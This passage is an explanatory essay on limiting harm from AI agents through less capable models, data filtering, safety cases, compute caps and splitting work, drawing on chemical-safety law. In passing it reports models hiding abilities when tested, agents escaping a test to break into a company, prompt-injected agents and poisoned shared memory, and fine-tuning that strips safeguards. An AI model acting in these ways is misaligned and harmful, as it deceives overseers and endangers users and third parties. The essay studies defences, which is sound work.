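Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse increase the pressure to grant more access, because they become more useful with each account a person connects. An assistant that reads incoming email, sees its owner's private accounts and makes purchases has all three properties that Meta's rule keeps apart. Meta conceded in 2025 that the rule would be hard to apply to some of the most sought-after uses, such as background agents, where asking for approval is disruptive.

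OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. The limits most likely to last are therefore those users barely notice, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. Someone can give a holiday-booking agent a prepaid card and its own email address and lose very little. But an agent that manages a person's main inbox can't work without access to it, just as a refinery can't operate without gasoline on site.

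## Using a less capable model

When an agent needs broad access to do its job, the company deploying it can still choose which model gets that access. Using a less capable model is a form of substitution, and the ideal substitute would lack only the dangerous abilities.

A developer can try to make a less capable model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It can also train the model as usual and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call *unlearning*, or release a version of its best model with some abilities reduced or blocked. A deployer can choose a smaller or more specialised model for the job. Filtering comes closest to Kletz's slogan, "What you don't have, can't leak", because the model never learns the material that was removed.

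### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were small by the standards of the leading companies.

The researchers wanted models that knew nothing about the biology behind biological weapons. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions on topics such as modifying viruses. Experts had written the questions to be close to weapons work but harmless in themselves.

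To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. They then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the training.

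Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent on the test, so the researchers removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

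Anyone who has a model's weights can *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on text they choose. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had added protection after training.

Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard by accident. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. But the same fine-tuning quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method applied to an already trained model that scrambles its internal processing of harmful text. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove that kind of protection without meaning to.

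Filtering left a large gap because the models could still use the missing facts when given them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain much of the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the facts are on the first page of results, but less so when a strong model can find and combine dozens of obscure papers faster than its user could.

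Circuit breaking partly closed the gap, because those models failed even when given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. The researchers also tried training models on false biology, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless internal activity, while the model processes other text much as before. The knowledge tends to return quickly under fine-tuning, which suggests that RMU mostly hides it.

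In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared data filtering with RMU, an unlearning method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing a filter that removed individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many, so filtering is not always much more durable than unlearning.

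The finer filter works better because dangerous material also turns up in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from snippets quoted in English documents. Their finely filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for the document filter. Asked about health, the finely filtered model produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It also became slightly worse at biology, which the filter was not meant to remove.

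Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, matching took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression.

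That is a twentyfold improvement on filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* lasted for 300 million, probably because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can probably learn the vocabulary and style long before it can answer specific questions. The number of tokens a filter is said to resist therefore means little unless the test is specified.

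The most discouraging result comes from models that work with proteins instead of language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing. The filter's effect was also uneven, since most of the loss in predicting the effects of mutations was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

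Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 training steps is not much, because anyone who can run 100 can easily run more. They hoped that obtaining the text would be the obstacle, since the documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Obtaining data is less of an obstacle for viral proteins, because their sequences are in public databases.

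Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities, still call data filtering the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a published model. Both assessments can be right, because the other safeguards are so easy to remove. Filtering is more effective when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune them, because an attacker then has to supply the missing facts in the conversation.

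### Several versions from one training run

Filtering removes knowledge for everybody, including vaccine researchers who need virology. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of customer, but training a leading model even once is very expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method, called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

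The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced five versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The versions also resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well as the filtered models. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, GRAM limited performance on the excluded subjects better than filtering did. The filtered model performed as well on those subjects as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM.

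This counts as inherently safer if the developer deletes the module before handing over the model, because the customer then has nothing to switch back on. If the developer instead keeps the module on a server and turns it off for most customers, the limit is only a setting. Roland and colleagues report that turning a module back up fully restores the ability.

### Smaller and narrower models

The shop could deal with late parcels using a small model instead of a general-purpose one. The small model would label each email "late", "lost" or "damaged", and an ordinary program would look up the order and calculate the refund. A hostile email could at worst get the wrong label. The small model lacks most of the dangerous abilities, so nobody has to list them in advance. It is also cheaper to run.

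Weaker models are often easier to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Going back to the older model might therefore let more attacks succeed, though each would hijack a less capable agent.

Suppose the shop does use an agent, and one hostile email in 1,000 hijacks the stronger model, which then finds a way to all $60,000 of the shop's money. One in 200 hijacks the weaker model, which can reach only the $5,000 in the refund account. The expected loss from each hostile email is $60 with the stronger model and $25 with the weaker one. If the shop blocks access to the rest of its money, the stronger model can also lose only $5,000, so its expected loss falls to $5 while the weaker model's stays at $25.

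These numbers are invented, but they show that a weaker model is most useful when the agent has broad access or nobody is sure what it can reach. When access is tightly restricted, reliability may matter more.

A narrow model can also be dangerous within its speciality. A protein model can't write an email or break into a server, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that somebody could use one to help design a new pathogen. The model's small size makes it easier to share and modify.

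Some researchers want whole industries to rely on narrower systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task such as translation, without needing one general agent that pursues its own goals. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would suggest theories to account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system could also estimate how likely an agent's next action was to do harm.

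The Scientist AI would have less autonomy, but not necessarily less knowledge. The proposal is aimed mainly at systems that pursue harmful goals. A malicious user would still be a problem, because the AI might be very good at answering questions about viruses.

The writer Gwern Branwen had made the main economic objection to such plans in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that an agent will be faster and cheaper than a tool that only gives advice, because a person has to read the advice and act on it. Agents will also be more intelligent, Branwen argued, because they can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use their computation.

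The market has so far moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. Bengio and colleagues report that companies released agents much faster in 2025, and that the open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. A developer can also easily turn an adviser into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out that step.

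Branwen's argument is strongest where speed and initiative are valuable, as in trading or software development. A shop gains very little from initiative in a model that sorts its emails. Narrow models can remain in use for many such jobs even if other models win the most lucrative ones.

### Arguing that a system could not do the harm

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for AI usually rest on one of three arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (*inability*), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability (*control*), or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm (*alignment*).

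For an AI model, the counterpart of inherent safety is lacking a dangerous ability. If a model can't write working attack software, preventing it from doing so doesn't depend on whether a filter is switched on or what the model is inclined to do.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, chooses test tasks to stand in for the real harm, and shows that the model fails them.

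Evidence that a model lacks an ability is much weaker than a gauge reading on a tank. If a model does not show the ability in a test, that shows only that the testers did not get it out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their own attacks set only a lower limit on what their models could do. Lee and colleagues say that a model's risks change with its instructions, tools and later training, and that a supplier may update a model without telling the company that wrote the safety case. Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can recognise a test and may hide what they can do.

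A good inability argument has to show that the model fails even after skilled people have fine-tuned it and given it tools. Filtering the training data would help, because resistance to fine-tuning is evidence that the knowledge really is missing.

### From inability to safeguards

While models were plainly too weak to help with a weapon, developers could rely on that weakness for safety. Anthropic stopped relying on it for its best model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not shown that the model could do this, but it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution.

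O'Brien and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as expecting that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a similar threshold within months. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution.

By July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5, the precaution had become routine. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model passes the threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, and treats it as though it does. The protections include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "not negligible".

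All of these are added-on protections. Anthropic also says that when they are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it may discuss the question in less detail. This is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but if a protection later fails, outsiders may not know how dangerous the model is without it.

Developers can still argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, if that harm takes more skill. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, claims that the model can't undermine the company's tests of its behaviour, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. Such claims don't stay true for long, because developers are working to make their models more reliable at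 these tasks.

### Reduced and restricted releases

In April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back from the public. Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber skills. It also added filters to block dangerous requests and let security professionals apply for fuller access.

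In June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Switching to a less capable model is an active measure because a detector has to trigger it, even though it resembles substitution. If the detector misses a dangerous request, the full model answers. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's admission that harmless requests also sometimes trigger the safeguards.

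Handing a request to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, reduces the hazard but does not remove it. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but CyberScoop describes its cyber abilities as impressive, and Anthropic gives it ASL-3 protections.

The advantage of a switch is that it can be set differently for different users. i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version of Fable 5 with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. GRAM's modules could allow something similar, except that the cyber ability would be missing instead of blocked.

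### When the useful skill is the dangerous one

All four methods work best when the dangerous ability is separate from the useful ones. Facts about a particular virus may come from a small number of documents, and most users will never need them. Skill at breaking into computers is harder to isolate, because it depends on the same understanding of code that a programmer needs.

One of Anthropic's Mythos models wrote a working attack on the operating system FreeBSD, using a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to write such attacks. Because the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, there was no obvious set of training documents to filter out. The same improvements also made the model better at fixing flaws.

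Opus 5 is a partial test of whether a developer can separate the two. Anthropic did not specifically train it for cyber tasks, but it is still better at them than Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that in one set of tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5.

Withholding the training seems to have done little to limit the search for flaws, and may have done more to limit attacks. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two models differ in other ways and Mythos 5 may be better at long, difficult tasks. The gap is still encouraging, since a defender can often repair a flaw without writing a complete attack. However, an attacker could use another model, or their own skill, to exploit a flaw that Opus 5 had found.

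Anthropic also separates uses by whether the customer supplies source code, the form in which programmers write software, or a finished program. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards block the same search in finished programs, along with requests to write attacks. The reasoning is that a company normally has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the finished program. This distinction works less well for open-source software, whose code anybody can read. It also prevents a hospital from using the model to check a program it bought.

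When the skills that help attackers can't be separated from those that help defenders, a model without them is also less useful for defence. TechSpot reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. A model too weak to help an attacker would probably have missed many of them. Restricting a strong model to vetted organisations keeps the benefit, but it is a procedural measure that depends on the vetting and on every organisation keeping its access secure.

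Most deployments, including the shop's, do not need the dangerous skill. A software company with access to both models could use Opus 5 to search its code every day, and use Mythos 5 only for the few flaws that its engineers can't assess without a working attack. Mythos 5 would work on a test copy of the system with no connection to the live one.

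## Limiting compute

The software company could also limit how long Mythos 5 works on the test copy, or how many instances of the model run at once. Both are limits on compute, but most laws and proposals about compute target the computation used to train a model.

### Training, speed and budget

For each token it produces, a language model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many per token. The usual estimate for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text is therefore

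training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

Running speed is measured in operations per second. If the same model produces 50 tokens a second, it does 2 × 100 billion × 50, or 10^13, operations a second. A budget is the total number of operations that one task or deployment may use, which equals the speed multiplied by the time.

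Running speed is the rate at which an agent uses compute. A budget is a total amount that the agent uses up as it works, and the agent has to stop when the budget is gone. Training compute is also a total, but the developer has already used it to make the model, and running the model doesn't draw on it.

For the shop, a limit on training compute might rule out the strongest models. A speed limit would restrict how many emails the agent handles in an hour. A budget would restrict how much work it does on one email before it stops and asks a clerk. Suppose an ordinary email takes 5,000 tokens and the shop allows 20,000. An agent that gets stuck in a loop, or follows a hostile email's instructions to hunt for passwords, would stop within seven minutes. That is useful, but no practical budget would have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting the database, which took nine seconds.

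A compute budget set in software can be changed like any other setting. If the shop instead runs the model on a single computer of its own, the hardware limits the model's speed until somebody buys another computer.

### Threshold quantities in chemical law

Chemical regulators have long used the quantity of a chemical on a site to decide which sites need attention. The American accident prevention rules apply to a process that holds more than 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) of chlorine. The company must analyse its worst-case release and file a risk management plan.

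The EU's Seveso III Directive has two levels of requirements. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, it must also produce a safety report and emergency plans.

Both laws allow larger stocks, but a company can avoid the duties by holding less, which gives it a reason to minimise. An American water works stays below the threshold with one standard one-ton container, which holds 2,000 pounds of chlorine, but exceeds it with two connected containers.

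These thresholds work reasonably well because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine doesn't change from year to year. The law can also set a different threshold for each substance, such as 10,000 pounds for propane in the United States.

### The European and Californian thresholds

AI laws use a single compute threshold for all general-purpose models, whatever they have learned. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classify it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt.

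*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a model with this classification to test it, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

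A chemical company can drop below a threshold by using up its stock, but a developer cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above that figure even if the developer runs it on a single computer for an hour a week.

Both thresholds were still in force in late 2026. Penalties have backed the EU's threshold since 2 August. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover and the power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the unit responsible for AI safety has only about 40 people.

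The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. That left regulators in an unclear position in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, built around transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's current law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

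That may change. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline standards, mandatory independent auditors and a power to shut down AI agents in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes a lawyer who compares the shutdown power to a fire extinguisher. The comparison fits because both are added-on protections that somebody has to operate in time.

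Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the proposals also include a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Such a cap could be a fixed compute budget for a developer's internal research agents. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but it does not limit those agents' compute.

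### Aguirre's hard caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants limits that developers may never cross. In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, he argues that governments should prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because nobody could control it. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 operations and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. The first cap was larger than the compute behind any system that existed when he proposed it.

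A cluster of chips running at the speed cap of 10^20 operations a second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the cap of 10^27 total operations. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 total operations or 10^18 operations a second.

Aguirre counts training compute more broadly than California does. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Under the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the small model's training compute includes the compute used to train the large one. Otherwise a developer could transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that counted as harmless.

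Under this scheme, governments would prohibit models above either cap until an international agreement raised that cap. A developer that stayed at or below a tenth of each cap could claim ordinary liability instead of the stricter liability Aguirre wants for the most dangerous systems.

Chips would help enforce the limits. A regulator or manufacturer could license a chip for a set amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. Large clusters would report their use and send remote requests for more. A hardware limit is much harder to change than a setting, but it still depends on the chip's security and on whoever grants the permission.

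### How many copies fit under the speed cap

The speed cap sounds tight until one converts it into copies of a model. The answer depends on the following assumptions:

- The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token.
- It does two operations per parameter.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, roughly nine times as fast as a person reads.
- The cap applies to the chips' rated speed, and the chips achieve 30 per cent of it in practice.
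- The work of reading instructions and documents is small enough to ignore.

If R is the cap, u the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve, N the number of parameters and s the tokens per second, the number of copies is

n = (u × R) / (2 × N × s)

The top line is 0.3 × 10^20 and the bottom line is 10^13, so n is three million.

The last assumption is generous, because agents read a great deal. If each copy reads ten tokens for every one it writes, and both take the same compute per token, the number of copies falls to about 270,000. A model ten times as large would reduce it to about 27,000, which is still a lot of fast workers for one system. The cap also applies to the combined compute of separate systems only if regulators count them as connected.

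This might not trouble Aguirre. His caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool, unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. His proposals on liability and licensing are meant to address those systems.

A company limiting its own deployment needs a far lower compute limit. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations a second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10^15 operations a second per chip. Under the original assumptions, a company that wanted to run no more than 100 copies would need about four chips.

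Aguirre also equates 10^18 operations a second with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which implies that each B200 is ten times as fast as an H100. That is true only if the B200 works with four-bit numbers. With the 16-bit numbers behind the H100 figure, it is less than three times as fast. A law that counts operations therefore has to specify which operations count, or developers will choose the definition that favours them most.

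### Does more compute mean more danger?

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Both links are loose.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in two and a half years, which is the difference between the Californian and European thresholds. After five years, a model that once needed 10^27 operations would need about 10^25. This rate may not hold for the leading language models, but Aguirre says that if it does, a compute limit would not be useful for very long.

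*Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act says that the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, but it doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the threshold is meant to mark a level of danger, it should fall, because developers will be able to reach that level with less compute. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should rise, because the leading developers keep using more compute.

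The European Commission gives the second explanation, that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

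California has the same problem. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a "frontier model" so that it keeps applying to models at the frontier. Raising the compute threshold would spare small companies some paperwork, but a model does not become less dangerous because someone else has built a bigger one. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This may happen soon, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models with downloadable weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

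Training compute also misses what a model gains from working longer on each problem. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing a working attack on each attempt, and can run the attack to see whether it works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64 per cent after 20 attempts and over 99 per cent after 100, with no extra training compute. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Extra running compute can still make up for some lack of skill, whether it is used for more attempts or for longer reasoning within one attempt.

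Finally, a small model can have a dangerous speciality. By the 6 × N × D estimate, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than one four-hundredth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Even so, filtering the training data measurably reduced the models' knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. The unfiltered versions would probably not have helped an attacker much, but they had acquired some of this knowledge with far less compute than the threshold.

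*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a forum post, estimates a 75 per cent chance that, after a few years of work on the algorithms, one high-end gaming PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This is a guess, and the author says it could easily change. If it is even roughly right, a cap on running speed that still allowed ordinary computers could not prevent human-level AI, though it could limit the number of copies.

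### Why compute is still worth counting

The best argument for compute limits is that compute is easier to measure than the alternatives. Experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on how many chips a company has and how long it ran them. Aguirre also points out that software is easy to copy and send across a border, while advanced chips are scarce and expensive. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

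Large clusters are also hard to hide. A data centre would need about 100,000 H100 chips to reach Aguirre's speed cap. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 70 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. The four chips that could run 100 copies use about as much power as an electric kettle.

This makes compute useful for identifying the largest developers, but unreliable for finding every dangerous model. The EU and California mostly use it for the first purpose, as a quick way to decide who must do more demanding tests. A hard cap needs a more accurate threshold, because a mistake either bans a harmless model or permits a dangerous one. A cap will also get harder to maintain, as Aguirre accepts, because faster chips will give smaller clusters the same computing power.

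A company limiting its own agent avoids much of this difficulty because it knows which model it is running and can convert compute directly into tokens, emails or attempts. In the example of the model that writes attacks, a limit of five attempts instead of 100 would cut the chance of success from over 99 per cent to 23 per cent. The company would have to recalculate the limit whenever it upgraded the model, since a better one might need only a single attempt.

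## Dividing work among many AI systems

A strict limit on one agent does little good if a company runs a hundred of them. But a hundred agents with limited access may be safer than one with access to everything. Thurston found a similar benefit in boilers that divide their water among many tubes. For agents, the benefit depends mostly on whether they can fail together.

### Eight small tanks instead of one

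Suppose a site keeps all its explosive material in one tank, then divides it equally among n tanks placed far apart. By the cube-root rule for blasts, each small tank has a damage radius 1/n^(1/3) as long as the original's. Area is proportional to the square of the radius, so the explosion of one small tank damages

1 / n^(2/3)

of the area that the original tank would have damaged. With eight tanks, that is a quarter.

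There are now eight tanks that can explode, however. If each explodes as often as the original did, the average damage per year is multiplied by

n × 1 / n^(2/3) = n^(1/3)

which is 2 for eight tanks. The worst single explosion falls to a quarter, and the yearly average doubles.

A site might reasonably accept this, because one disaster that overwhelms the local hospitals may be worse than several accidents that don't. The average also matches the large tank's if each small tank fails half as often. That is plausible if most failures start in the walls and welds, since a small tank has less of both, but less plausible if they start in the valves and hose connections, because every tank needs its own set.

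The claim about the worst explosion assumes that the tanks fail independently, meaning that one tank's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of steel, makes several supposedly separate units fail together.

Suppose each tank has a 1 per cent chance of exploding in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all eight explode in the same year is 0.01^8, or one in 10^16. If instead a tenth of each tank's failures come from a fault that destroys all eight, the chance of losing them all rises to one in 1,000 a year. In that worst case, the tanks would damage 8 × 1/4 = 2 times the area that the original tank would have, because they are far apart. The average area damaged per year is the same as with independent failures.

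Splitting can work better for AI agents than for tanks. Suppose a shop divides its $40,000 refund budget equally among eight agents. The most that one hijacked agent can lose falls to $5,000, an eighth of the total, instead of the quarter that the cube-root rule gives for tanks. The average loss may also fall. A tank corrodes whether or not anyone uses it, but an agent that reads an eighth of the emails will meet only about an eighth of the hostile ones. The eight agents together would then be hijacked about as often as one agent reading all the emails, and each hijacking would lose an eighth as much.

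Dividing the work limits the damage one agent can do only if the shop also divides access to the records. If each of the eight agents can read all 40,000 customer records, any of them can leak all 40,000, and a thief has eight logins to try instead of one.

### When engineers count several stores as one

The American process-safety rule for workplaces, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas. A company with 20,000 pounds could try to avoid the rule by dividing it among four tanks. The rule therefore treats vessels as a single process if they are connected, or if they are separate but placed so that the chemical could be involved in a release.

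OSHA (2007), which enforces the rule, explained in an official interpretation that the important quantity is how much of a chemical could escape at one time. A plant that uses small amounts of a chemical at scattered locations doesn't have to add them up, because a single accident is unlikely to release them all.

Deciding what counts as a connection can be hard. In 2012 a steam boiler exploded at the Wynnewood refinery in Oklahoma and killed two employees. The boiler contained none of the chemicals that the rule covers, but pipes carried its steam to a unit that did contain them and brought gas from that unit back as fuel. OSHRC (2019), the commission that reviews OSHA's citations, decided that a vessel can become part of a process through its connections or its location.

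A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The refinery had argued that a connected vessel should count only if it could contribute to a catastrophic release, according to *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The majority held that the connection was enough.

ATF's *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials*, part of the American federal regulations, sets how far explosives must be stored from inhabited buildings. A store of 1,000 pounds behind a barricade must be at least 400 feet from the nearest one, and a store of 8,000 pounds at least 800 feet. Eight times the quantity therefore needs twice the distance, as the cube-root rule predicts. The pattern holds from 125 pounds, which needs 200 feet, to 64,000 pounds, which needs 1,565 feet.

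Two barricaded stores of 1,000 pounds must also be at least 36 feet apart. If they are closer, the law treats them as one store holding the combined quantity. Eight such stores this close together would have to be 800 feet from the nearest house instead of 400.

The 36 feet is presumably there to stop one explosion from setting off the next. The stores' damage areas can still overlap, so a family living 400 feet away might be inside several of them. The calculation for eight tanks assumed they were much farther apart than the law requires stores to be.

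The appeals court's test would be too broad for AI systems. Almost all agents are connected to each other in some way through the internet, so nearly all of them would count as one system. OSHA's reasoning is more useful because a company can ask how much harm one stolen password, hostile message or faulty model could cause at one time.

### What AI deployments share

Suppose a software company runs agents that handle late parcels for eight shops. The agents may share credentials, memory, messages or weights, although they are nominally eight small deployments.

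Shared credentials act like a pipe between tanks. If all eight agents use the same password for the company's database, a thief who gets it from one agent can read the customer records of all eight shops. Separate passwords prevent this only if each one gives access to just one shop's records.

Shared memory can spread a problem between agents even if nothing is stolen. For example, the agents might keep shared notes on handling unusual refunds. If one agent copies a hostile instruction from an email into the notes, the other seven will read it later.

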